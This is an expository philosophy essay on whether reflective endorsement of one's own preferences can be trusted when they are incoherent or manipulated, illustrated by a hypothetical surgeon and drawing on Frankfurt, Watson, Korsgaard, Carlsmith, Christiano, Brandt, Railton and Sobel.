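# Reflective endorsement of one's own preferences: whether it can be trusted when they are incoherent or were formed under manipulation

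## The question and the terms it needs

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of her own preferences after considering them, the reasons for them and the consequences of acting on them. People use it to test what they really want, asking whether they stand by a job, a marriage or a habit. Philosophers of well-being and welfare economists use versions of the same test to distinguish the preferences that bear on a person's good from hasty and confused ones. They disagree about how much the test can show, especially when a person's preferences conflict with one another or when someone else shaped them.

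Nora, a hypothetical thirty-eight-year-old surgeon, takes a month off after a bad winter and asks herself whether she wants this life or has merely kept going. She thinks about the hours, the patients, the money and the teaching job she could have instead, and concludes that she does want it. A year later, her aunt tells her that when Nora was twelve, her father decided she should go into medicine. He asked her cello teacher to stop praising her, often invited doctors with good stories to dinner, and was warm when she talked about hospitals and distracted when she talked about music. Nora had checked her beliefs about surgery, and they were true, but she had not considered her father's influence because she did not know about it. She still likes the work. Should her earlier conclusion now count for less?

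### Preference, good, incoherence, manipulation

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) defines a preference as a relation between a person and two things, one of which she prefers to the other. Because a desire is for only one thing, preferences capture differences in strength that counting satisfied desires would miss. Someone who wants a good job and a new bicycle satisfies one desire by getting either, but she is better off with only the job than with only the bicycle. A preference is also an attitude, not a choice, although some economists use the word for whatever a person is disposed to choose. A sick person can prefer to be well even when nothing she could choose would make her well.

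A person's good, or well-being, is what makes her life go well for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the example of a gift to charity to distinguish this from moral value. The gift may be morally good and good for its recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is still an open question. If Nora stays in surgery because the district has no other surgeon, her reason may be excellent but concern her patients' good more than her own.

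Preferences are incoherent when no single ranking fits them all. Greaves and Lederman imagine a person who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream. Most philosophers hold that "better off than" cannot form such a cycle, so at least one of the three preferences must fail to match what is better for her. Behavioural economists study another problem, in which people choose differently between the same options when a seemingly irrelevant detail changes. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) starts from this problem.

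Manipulation is influence that changes a person's attitudes by bypassing or exploiting her capacity to assess reasons. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and Nora's case shows why. Her father brightened when she mentioned medicine, as many parents would. The arrangement with the cello teacher is a clearer instance of manipulation, because Nora took the teacher's silence as information about her playing.

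Finally, endorsement is more than liking. Nora could enjoy operating but, on reflection, disapprove of the life it gives her. On one well-known account, endorsement is a higher-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have.

### Two ways to trust an endorsement

The philosopher David Enoch, a critic of theories that define a person's good by her own responses, drew a contrast that bears directly on Nora's question. It makes sense to replace a watch's battery because the time of day is independent of the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the reading of this one watch determined what time it was, a flat battery would not be a defect, and accuracy would give nobody a reason to replace it. Sobel quotes and answers Enoch's contrast in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

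Endorsement could be evidence of what is good for a person, or it could make something good for her. On the evidence reading, Nora's approval indicates that surgery is good for her, but it can be mistaken. On the constitutive reading, her approval (or the attitudes it expresses) makes surgery good for her, so it is unclear what a mistake would be.

Welfare economists have a practical interest in the evidence reading because they measure how well off people are by what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying preferences does not constitute well-being, even when the preferences are informed and rational.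 Hersch sets out a version of the evidence reading in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, on which a choice is evidence when the person has true beliefs about her options, competently evaluates which of them is good for her, and aims at her own good in choosing. Someone who meets these conditions will not drink a glass that she knows contains arsenic. Someone who drinks it may not know what arsenic is, may be in despair, or may be trying to convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. Her choice does not show that the drink is good for her in any of these cases.

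The condition about competence is hard to apply, because checking whether somebody judges her own good well requires an idea of her good that does not come from her judgement. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment helps and illness harms, which people accept whatever their theory of well-being. Hersch objects that the same platitudes support other measures equally well, including life-satisfaction surveys, and so give no guidance when the measures disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also thinks that nobody has yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough. The same difficulty applies to reflection. Platitudes about tiredness support the view that Nora is probably a better judge after a month's rest than after a night shift, but no platitude covers whether she is better suited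 to surgery or to the cello.

The constitutive reading belongs to subjectivism about well-being, the view that something is good for a person because of her own favourable attitudes to it. Sobel insists that these attitudes must explain why it is good for her. A subjectivist and her opponent might agree on everything that is good for Nora and still disagree about why. Objectivists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit a person for reasons other than her wanting or enjoying them. Hedonists hold that only pleasure benefits her. Pleasure is a state of her own mind, but hedonists think it is good for her whether or not she approves of it. For hedonists, as for objectivists, her endorsement is therefore only evidence of what is good for her.

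An objectivist can say of the aunt's story that the father's scheme did not change the value of friendship or achievement, though it may have made Nora a worse judge of her own life. He may even have chosen well for her. A subjectivist can say that by changing what Nora wants, her father may have changed what is good for her. Some subjectivists will accept that. Others will want to discount attitudes that have the wrong origin, and must then explain why her attitudes have authority in general but these do not. On hybrid theories, certain goods benefit a person only if she wants or enjoys them, so a hybrid theorist can treat Nora's approval as necessary for the benefit but not sufficient.

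The experience of reflecting seems to favour the evidence reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion and not the reverse. People want to write a great novel, for example, because they think it is a good thing to do. During her month off, Nora thought about surgery itself and only a little about her own desire for it. But the point is weaker for some objects of desire. In Sobel's example, a person finds out which ice cream she likes best, and there is no further fact about the best flavour for her to get wrong. A career is partly like the novel and partly like the ice cream, which may be why intuitions about Nora are so unsteady.

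Even on the constitutive reading, a person's endorsement can be mistaken. Thoma separates the attitudes from which a person's deliberation starts, roughly her ends, from those she forms in deliberating, which mostly concern means. If Nora fundamentally wants to be useful to people she knows by name, and teaching would give her more of that than surgery, then her endorsement of surgery is mistaken by her own standards. It is unclear how she could be mistaken about the ends themselves. Many subjectivists allow more correction than this by appealing to what a person would want if fully informed. Enoch thinks they are not entitled to do so, for the reason the watch illustrates. Sobel's article defends the practice, and Enoch replied to it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

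Few theories make the person's own verdict final. Plant (2020) argues that individuals decide what makes their lives go well only on life-satisfaction theories and the global desire theory, which is based on desires about one's life as a whole. He thinks these are the same view and finds it implausible. So the strictest constitutive reading is much narrower than subjectivism.

### Why defer to what a person now prefers

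The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good for a person must connect with something they would find compelling or attractive, and that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo illustrates this with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Claiming that work, family and faith are nevertheless good for Ann seems to ignore how she experiences them.

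How much authority this gives to her preferences depends on what kind of connection is needed. The resonance constraint, one common version, says a thing is good for a person only if she values that thing itself. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong. Health is good for infants and cats, even though they do not value anything in the relevant sense. Someone whose days are full of enjoyment but who does not value enjoyment surely does better than someone who spends a lifetime staring at a wall. He proposes a looser requirement, that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the good. Railton's own sentence also concerns what a person would find attractive "if he were rational and aware", and Sobel notes that a person need not feel alienated from a flavour she would love but has not tried. The argument from alienation therefore rules out a good to which Nora would be indifferent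 under all conditions, but it does not make her present verdict decisive.

Another argument for deferring to Nora is that she knows more about her life, having lived it, than her would-be correctors do. Thoma mentions humility about what is good for others as a reason for economists to defer to people's own views, and one can accept that reason without being a subjectivist. But the argument depends on Nora knowing more than others do, so its strength varies with the subject. She knows better than anyone how it feels to finish a long operation, but she may know very little about a life she has never tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan, trained as a monk from his earliest years, who is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener and chooses to stay because he has no conception of either. Nora's aunt also knew more than Nora did about where Nora's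 wants came from.

The argument from respect does not require Nora to be right. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, reports the philosopher Daniel Groll's view that acting paternalistically towards a competent adult always violates her right to decide, and so is always wrong to some degree. An objectivist can agree, because a theory of what is good for people does not by itself license anyone to impose it. One can consistently think that Nora has chosen badly and that nobody may choose for her. For the same reason, the argument cannot show that her choice is good for her. It also has an odd result in her case, because the father overrode her judgement long before anyone thought of deferring to it, and deferring to her now respects her but also gives him what he wanted.

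### Ordinary cases against

A preference can be doubtful even when nobody has manipulated the person who holds it. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train and believes he must leave home at six. He therefore prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past, although half past would be early enough and he likes being at home. His preference rests on an error about the journey, and he would drop it if someone told him so. Sobel's example of a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, though the two are incompatible, has the same structure, except that she couldn't correct her error by looking up a simple fact like a train time.

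Weakness of will is often listed alongside false belief, but it bears on reflection differently. Hersch describes a smoker who knows that she could quit, correctly judges that smoking is bad for her, and keeps smoking. Her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her, but her reflective judgement is sound. The case counts against inferring what is good for a person from her behaviour and, if anything, in favour of asking her.

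Regret is harder to interpret. If the woman marries and the marriage fails, her regret corrects the earlier preference, because she has learned something she did not know. But people also regret things in a low mood, or after circumstances have changed them, and then the regret shows only that two of their judgements conflict, not which one to believe. Nora also could not have consulted, during her month off, regrets she did not yet have.

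### Input, procedure, output

Describing reflective endorsement as a process makes it easier to see where these problems arise. The input is the attitudes a person starts with. The procedure is gathering information, hearing arguments and letting some time pass. The output is endorsement or rejection.

Sobel's ice cream tasting is a simple example of a good procedure for examining preferences. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each, and varies the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which flavour ought to win. Such care would catch Ahmed's error. Other procedures alter the preferences they are meant to examine. Thoma imagines someone who would no longer want to read or learn anything if she had all publicly available information. That is no evidence about whether learning is worthwhile for her now,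 while she is ignorant, so Thoma requires that the reasoning leave a person's fundamental attitudes unchanged.

Reflection can fail to produce a determinate answer. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose method Thoma defends, first set aside choices that are clearly mistakes. If a person's remaining choices between two options still reverse with the circumstances, they treat it as indeterminate which option is better for her. If she forces herself to answer yes or no anyway, she might have given the opposite answer on another day.

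Nora's procedure was sound and its result was clear, but the tasting can't show whether her tastes should be trusted. Under the fairest possible conditions, it would find the flavour she likes best today, and it would give the same result if someone had spent her childhood training her palate to prefer that flavour.

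## Endorsing one's own desires from a higher level

In a tasting, a person compares her likings side by side. On another view of endorsement, she approves of some of her desires from a higher level, and her approval has authority because it comes from that level. If this view is right, Nora's approval of her wish to operate is more than another fact about what she likes, and it might carry weight whatever her father did.

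### Three addicts

The best-known version is Harry Frankfurt's, from 1971. Frankfurt wanted to explain free will and what makes someone a person, not to offer a theory of well-being. He starts with first-order desires to do or have something, such as to sleep or to operate. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order one. A person's will, in his usage, is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.

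A person can want to have a desire and also want not to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but who has no wish at all to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" only when someone wants a particular desire to move them to act. If Nora wants her love of surgery to be what gets her out of bed in January, she has a second-order volition, and she can have it only if she already wants to operate.

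Frankfurt illustrates the difference this makes with two addicts who have the same physical dependence. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail, but it never does. Because he has taken a side, he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will, even though both desires are in his mind. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton. He may feel the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one prevails. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons, but intelligent people can be wantons too, since someone may reason well about how to get the drug without having any such preference.

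Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is equally addicted but delighted about it. If his craving began to fade, he would do something to revive it. Frankfurt holds that this man's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has the will he wants. Frankfurt adds that if someone else had addicted him on purpose, he and that person could both be fully responsible, just as two people who flick separate switches for one lamp at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light. On this view, an endorsed desire can be a person's own even if someone else implanted it, a conclusion that many later writers reject.

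The willing addict makes it hard to infer what is good for a person from what he endorses. His approval makes the craving his own, in Frankfurt's sense, but doesn't settle whether the drug is good for him. Frankfurt also sets no standard for the approval. He allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. One willing addict might have carefully compared his life with the alternatives while another never considered them, and both would have the same structure of desires.

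### Only another desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why anybody should care about her higher-order volitions. Suppose Nora wants to operate, wants to stay in bed, and wants the first of these desires to win. Her second-order desire is a desire like the others, and nothing yet gives it the authority to settle the conflict between them. She could be a wanton about it, indifferent to whether it prevails. If a third-order desire is supposed to give it authority, the same question comes up about the third-order desire, and so on. Nobody has an infinite series of desires, and being of a higher order does not by itself give a desire authority at any level.

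In practice, someone whose first-order and second-order desires conflict can resolve the conflict by changing either. *It's Easy Being Free* argues, against hierarchical theories in general, that an agent may revise her second-order volitions to fit her first-order ones rather than the reverse, and that this may even be the more rational course. People also readily change their ideas of themselves under cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. A surgeon who wishes she cared more about her family can end the discomfort by giving up the wish. She then endorses all her desires, but she has changed her endorsement to fit the desires it was meant to assess.

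Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson objected that if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to consider any higher orders, the stopping point is arbitrary, and if the commitment itself gives the desire its standing, the levels are superfluous.

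Frankfurt tried again in 1987, in an essay on identification and wholeheartedness. He compared wholehearted commitment to checking a sum, an example that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) also discuss. A man adds a column of figures two or three times and then stops. If he stops because he is bored, the result has no special standing. But stopping is not arbitrary if he does it because he is confident that further checking would give the same answer, or that the remaining risk of error isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, a person who commits wholeheartedly does so without reservation and expects that more reflection would not change the commitment.

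This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, better than Watson's paper would lead one to expect, but the comparison with arithmetic is a problem. A sum has the same correct total whoever adds it, so confidence in the total can be well or badly founded. Nora's confidence has a similar basis only if endorsement is read as evidence, in which case her wholeheartedness can be as mistaken as a confident bookkeeper. On the constitutive reading, her confidence amounts to a prediction that she will stay confident. Enoch's watch example has the same problem.

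In 1992 Frankfurt proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no interest in changing how things are with her. This stops the regress, because a lack of interest is not another attitude that needs endorsement. But people can lack that interest for bad reasons, as those who are depressed or worn out often do. Frankfurt therefore requires that the lack of interest reflect the person's own understanding and evaluation of her condition, which brings back the evaluation that satisfaction was meant to replace. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, questions whether this series of amendments succeeds.

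It may be unfair to criticize Frankfurt's account for lacking normative foundations. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* suggests that critics who do so tend to overlook his aim of describing how a person avoids being passive about what she cares about. Scanlon, rereading twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed a similar shift, from asking which desires a person owns to describing an ideal of psychic health. According to the MIT notes, identification by then meant acceptance, and a person could accept a desire that she thought trivial or did not approve of. In his late lectures, Frankfurt (2005) looked to reason and love for the motives and constraints that govern a reflective life.

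The willing addict surely benefits from his psychic health, which spares him the misery of the unwilling addict. But this benefit comes from having no inner conflict, and he would get it just as well from wholehearted devotion to something else.

### Values instead of levels

Watson instead divides desires by their source, without ranking them by level. In his examples, a woman has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both want to do something they see no value in at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

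So a person has two systems that partly overlap. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that she combines with her factual beliefs to judge what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She is free to the extent that she can get herself to act on those judgements. Her values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

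On this account, Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and rarely by asking which of their desires they would like to act on. Once Nora has concluded that surgery is worth doing, the reasons that convinced her are also reasons to want to act on her desire to operate. Her second-order volition therefore follows her conclusion, as it seems to have done in her month off. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Normativity and the Will* reports a similar view from the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, for whom a desire becomes autonomous when the person affirms its ends rather than the desire itself.

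Watson's view also limits how far a person can reject her own values, because she can disown some of them only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she disowned all of them together, she would have no standpoint from which to judge and, in his view, no identity as an agent. She must therefore always rely on some of her values to examine the others, and Watson offers no guarantee that the values she relies on are sound.

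Watson describes two ways in which a person's evaluations can go wrong. First, a desire may colour her judgement for as long as it lasts, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while she wants it. The remedy is to ask her before the desire arises and after it passes. This would not work for the willing addict, who renews his craving whenever it weakens and so is never without it. Second, an upbringing can leave a person with an aversion that none of her judgements support, as when she recoils from divorce although she sees no justification for staying married. Watson classes such aversions with the appetites, however moral they feel. If Nora felt guilty whenever she imagined leaving medicine, but had no judgement to support the guilt, he would let her discount it.

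Nora's father influenced her judgement as well as her feelings. She judges surgery to be a good life, and in a cool moment she can say why. Watson's test would detect an influence on her feelings alone, as a mismatch between the two systems, but it misses her father's influence because the two systems agree.

Still, a judgement that surgery is a good life can be wrong about surgery in a way that a bare second-order volition cannot. This gives someone who treats endorsement as evidence a reason to prefer Watson's account, on which the level of the endorsement no longer matters.

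### Korsgaard's test and the Mafioso

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), tries to derive authority from reflection itself. Human beings can notice their own impulses and ask whether to act on them. Having an impulse does not settle the question. A person needs a reason, which for Korsgaard is an impulse that has survived this scrutiny. In the reflective endorsement test, the person asks whether she can will acting on a desire as a law for herself. If she can, she has a reason to act, and if she cannot, she has an obligation to refrain.

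The laws Nora can will depend on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She is a surgeon, a niece and a friend, and each of these identities rules out some actions. A surgeon does not leave a patient open on the table because she would rather go home, and if she did, she would lose her sense of who she is. For Korsgaard, obligations come from what such identities forbid.

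The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in the same volume with the example of an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he has to do something hideous that he would much prefer not to do, he tells himself that he could not live with himself if he shirked it. He has stepped back from his inclination, consulted his practical identity and found a law there. His experience has everything Korsgaard described as the experience of obligation, yet he feels obliged to commit a crime. Cohen also made a less remembered objection, that a person who makes her own laws can presumably repeal them.

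Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligation is real, but says he has a deeper one to give up the role that creates it. She thinks his mistake is that he stopped reflecting too early. If he kept asking why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that his particular identity matters to him only because he is a creature who needs some identity to act at all. So in valuing the code he is valuing his own humanity, and consistency requires him to value other people's humanity too.

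Much depends on that last step, because the Mafioso could grant that his own humanity is the source of his reasons and still ask what this has to do with his victim's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public by nature, much as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat only his own humanity as valuable. If this very ambitious argument fails, he passes the test with his code intact. If it succeeds, it refutes him, and his sincere endorsement at the point where he stopped reflecting did not protect him from error. Either way, his endorsement alone does little to show that his code is right. The argument also applies only to morality. It rules out murder but would not help Nora choose between the operating theatre and the cello.

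The upbringing that gave the Mafioso his code also gave him the standard by which he judges upbringings. So if he considers whether it was a good way to raise a boy, he will be grateful for it.

### A process that brings its own approval

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this oddity into a general problem for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. He asked what determines what counts as idealizing. If her present attitudes determine it, they become infallible on this point, and her attitudes about procedures override all her others for no clear reason, which was also Watson's complaint. If her idealized attitudes determine it, the account is circular, like telling a club that is split over voting rules to adopt whichever rule would win under the best voting rule.

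One could try to accept the circularity and require only that the process be self-ratifying, meaning that the person who comes out of it endorses it. E(v, p) means that a person with values v endorses process p. If Nora's present values are v0 and p would leave her with values p(v0), the requirement is that E(p(v0), p) be true.

Suppose Nora divides ten points between excellence in her craft and closeness to the people around her, and currently gives craft four. She is considering a fellowship at an extremely demanding hospital, after which she would give craft nine. She could also spend a year in her aunt's village, after which she would give craft one.

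| Nora's values afterwards | Endorses the fellowship? | Endorses the village year? |
|---|---|---|
| Craft 9, people 1 | Yes | No |
| Craft 1, people 9 | No | Yes |

After the fellowship, Nora says that it cured her of timidity and that the village would have wasted her. After the village, she is thankful to have escaped the person she was turning into. Both processes meet the requirement, because each gave her the values by which she endorses it. Yet the two later Noras disagree about everything that matters here, and a vote between them would be tied. Other processes, some of them grotesque, would also meet the requirement.

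Someone who has come to care about craft above all will think well of whatever made her care about it, because the world now has one more person devoted to craft. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is too easy to achieve, because anyone who can brainwash a person into new values can probably also get her to regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

The requirement does rule out some cases. A conversion fails it if the convert renounces it the next morning. So does training that teaches someone to value independent thinking, if she then finds out that her teachers drilled this value into her by rote. But even a failure is hard to interpret, because a person can reject the process that formed his values and still keep the values. A veteran, for example, may think that the war taught him what matters in life and still hold that nobody should learn it that way.

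Adding checks does not help much. Carlsmith describes trying to specify a process so careful that its output could simply be the truth about a person's values. In his example, ten copies of the person think for a thousand years, and another ten review every step. But the number ten is arbitrary, and nobody reviews the reviewers. He finds that he can always construct a better process than the last one, and compares the attempt to a contest to name the largest number. This is Watson's regress again, applied to procedures instead of desires.

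### Approval one step at a time

Paul Christiano, a researcher who commented on the essay, agreed that "whatever an idealized version of me would judge good" does not work as a definition of the good, but he thought it a useful rule of thumb. He proposed that the person change in small steps, with each version approving the next before the change happens, to avoid settling for just any self-ratifying process. In the notation above, Nora with values v0 must endorse the first step, which gives her values v1. With v1 she must endorse the second step, and so on.

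This rule requires approval from the person who has not yet changed, whereas self-ratification requires it from the person who already has. If Nora today would refuse to jump from four points to nine, the rule excludes the fellowship, however grateful she would be later. It also excludes conversions that make sense only in hindsight and values that someone implants without her noticing. For the first few steps, such as getting some rest, the rule seems plainly right, because Nora would approve of them at once and hardly anything she cares about would have to change.

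But a person can approve of each step in a series of changes without approving of the total change. Suppose that Nora, whatever her values are at the time, welcomes any change of one point and refuses anything larger. At four she approves of moving to five, at five she approves of moving to six, and after three more steps she reaches nine, which is where the fellowship would have taken her and where she refused to go at the start. She can also move down to one in three approved steps, so she can reach either of the rival value systems in the table. In both cases nobody overrides her, and she sincerely approves of each step in advance.

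The obvious repair, giving every earlier self a veto over every later one, would stop the drift but also prevent most of what people hope for from reflection. The Nora who starts at four would block everything above five or below three, so she could never arrive at a view that would shock her now. Such a veto would also let a ten-year-old who is certain that she will always care more about her horse than about any person make that prediction come true.

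A milder repair is to have the first Nora approve the method, wherever it leads. People do something like this when they go to university or into therapy, and it is often sensible. She is then relying on her opinion that steps of this kind tend to lead somewhere good. That opinion might be well founded, for example if she knows people who have taken the same route or has noticed how her own earlier changes turned out. But this belief about the method needs better support than her approval, since she could also approve of a bad method.

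The first self's horror doesn't prove that something went wrong either, since ordinary growing up can also produce someone the earlier self would have been horrified to become. Two chains can have the same approvals at every step even though one is growth and the other corruption. The difference lies in what happened at each step, such as whether she learned something true or only got used to something.

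Christiano expected his proposal to lose its value after a few steps, once the person had dealt with whatever was most obviously broken or urgent, and to leave open hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. He thought that even the easy steps involve value judgements, because a person is not a single coherent agent and an early step can shift the balance among desires that already conflict. Nora at four points would approve of a step to five and a step to three, and the rule permits both.

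## Asking what one would want with full information

Growth differs from corruption partly in that the person learns something true. Many philosophers have based a test of a person's good on that idea alone. They ask what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, regardless of what she approves of now.

Some philosophers ask what a person would want with full information because the simplest desire theory, on which something is good for a person if and only if she desires it, gives bad answers. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of someone who wants a strong drug because he does not know its long-term effects. Getting the drug would make him worse off. Sobel describes the opposite case, a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. He would miss something good if he got only what he wants.

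John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two options by asking people acquainted with both which they prefer. Henry Sidgwick wrote that if "good" is to be understood through desire, it must mean what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of how things would turn out. Full-information accounts define a person's good similarly, as what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed. This definition is attractive because it ties her good to her own motives while allowing her to be wrong about it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, adds that a link to motives helps explain why people normally care about their own good.

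### Brandt's therapy

Richard Brandt gave the most detailed procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person can do it without a therapist, by repeatedly picturing the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) lists the permitted sources: the accepted science of the person's day, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and logic. She may not use judgements about what is worth wanting, because Brandt meant the reflection to be free of values. A desire is rational if she would have it after this process, and Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire".

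Suppose Nora still plays the cello a little, and a friend asks her to play at a wedding on Saturday. At eleven she lost her place in a recital and people laughed, and she has dreaded audiences ever since. Under Brandt's treatment, she would picture the facts whenever the dread comes: wedding guests are kind and mostly talking, a wrong note harms nobody, and the laughter happened once, twenty-seven years ago. Brandt counts her aversion to playing as irrational if the dread fades after some weeks of this, and as rational if it never fades.

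That last verdict is odd, and Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, traces it to Brandt's idea that information is relevant to a desire only if it would change the desire. Piper's example is a man who wants to drink himself into oblivion and has read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the reading leaves his desire exactly as strong as before, then on this view the facts about his liver are irrelevant to whether the desire is rational, and nobody can accuse him of ignoring them. Piper concludes that Brandt's method distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but does not tell us which desires are rational.

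Brandt had reason to accept this, because if somebody else decided which facts *ought* to move the drinker, that person's values would enter a test meant to exclude them. But accepting it has a serious drawback, since a desire that survives the treatment may suit the person or may merely be stuck. The treatment is more informative when a desire does not survive it. If Nora's dread disappears once she pictures the wedding guests properly, it had depended on her not picturing them properly.

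### Railton's advisor

Peter Railton's version, from 1986, changes whose life the informed person is thinking about. Write N for the actual person and N⁺ for the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning. The two accounts then come to roughly this:

- Brandt: x is good for N if and only if N⁺ wants x.
- Railton: x is good for N if and only if N⁺, considering N's actual situation, wants N to want x.

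The two formulas give different answers about the wedding. After a successful treatment Nora would look forward to playing, so on Brandt's formula it is good for her to play. But the wedding is on Saturday and the treatment takes weeks, so she would still feel the dread in front of eighty guests, and her hands would shake. On Railton's formula, an informed and calm Nora considers what to want for the Nora who still has the dread, and she would probably want her to decline this time and start the treatment afterwards. Railton's answer is clearly better. Brandt could reach it too by describing the option as "playing while terrified", which the treated Nora would also reject. He would then be asking her to consider a condition she is no longer in, which Railton's formula already requires.

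It is less clear what standard the informed Nora should use in deciding what to want for the actual Nora. Shemmer imagines John, who wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, which would be good for John. An informed self could likewise want things for the actual self because they suit the informed self, so the account depends on her goodwill. But requiring her to be benevolent means requiring her to aim at the actual person's well-being, which is what the account is supposed to define. Shemmer's case of the wine drinker raises the same problem. A man with a trained palate loves expensive wine but would not want his untrained self to buy it, because the pleasure would not be worth the price. His advice is sensible, but he reached it by asking how much his untrained self would benefit.

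Shemmer tries to repair Railton's account by requiring that the advisor be able to justify the advice to the actual person, at least through someone that person has good reason to trust. Suppose full information would lead a man to a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. Once converted, he wants his former self to follow him. His former self has no good reason to, so on the repaired account the advice does not count. Shemmer thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton that gives definite answers, but that it no longer fits what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

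The circularity is a problem for a subjectivist who holds that the advisor's wishes *make* things good. She cannot assume the advisor is kind, because kindness involves wanting what is good for someone, which the advisor's wishes are supposed to determine. The circularity matters less to someone who treats an informed preference only as evidence of what is good, since they can stipulate a kind advisor, as one would when choosing a doctor.

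### More than one vivid picture

Both accounts require a person to picture the facts vividly. Velleman objects that how a fact affects her desires depends on how she represents it. Suppose ninety of every hundred patients survive an operation and ten die. Nora can picture this fact as ninety people going home or as ten families in a corridor. Both pictures are vivid and true, but they may leave her with quite different feelings about her work. What she would want after the treatment is indeterminate until someone specifies which picture to use, and the fact itself does not determine which is right.

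The natural reply is to have her use all of them, but then someone has to decide how long she spends on each. She could cover both the families and the homecomings by spending a week with the first and a minute with the second, or the reverse. The order might also matter, which raises separate problems.

A better reply is that some representations are more accurate than others. If Nora wants to know what it is like to operate at three in the morning, a memory of having done so is a better guide than a rota because it resembles the experience. This answers Velleman for facts about how an option would feel. It doesn't help with the ninety and the ten, which are not experiences of hers, so she cannot check a picture of them against how they would feel to her. His objection is therefore strongest where people care about something beyond their own experience, as surgeons usually do.

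### Living all the lives

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) asked how anyone could become fully informed. To know what is best for her overall, Nora's informed self must compare whole lives, including some that are nothing like each other. Sobel considered several ways she might learn about them.

A person can learn what life in a convent is like from a report only if she already has some of the sensibility that life requires. If she has never felt anything like devotion, she will learn mostly outward facts, such as the daily schedule.

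She might instead live the lives in turn, as a surgeon, then a nun, then a cellist. But then she would begin each life with memories of the earlier ones, and those memories would change it. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who remembers many first kisses from other lives can't experience one the way a person who has never kissed anyone would.

Amnesia would solve that problem. Nora could live each life, forget it before the next so that every first kiss was a first, and get all her memories back at the end. But once she had them back, she would still have to rank the lives from some point of view. As a nun she thought performing in concerts was vain, and as a cellist she thought the convent was a waste. If she sided with the cellist, it might be because she had the cellist's tastes, or because the cellist's life came last. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations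 a full-information account removes help shape people's capacity to value things at all.

There are two good replies to this objection, though neither saves the full-information account in its original form. The first is that people learn from ordinary comparisons even though these are imperfect too. A woman who has taught for a year and worked as a surgeon for ten knows something about which suits her better, although she did the two in a particular order and was older for the second. This supports using informed preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, but not as a definition of it. If Nora's good consists in what she would prefer when informed, there must be a fact about what she would prefer. Where different ways of informing her give different results, the subjectivist has to fall back on the second reply, that neither life is better for her. That may be acceptable for the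 convent and the concert platform, but it would be less so if it turned out to cover most serious choices.

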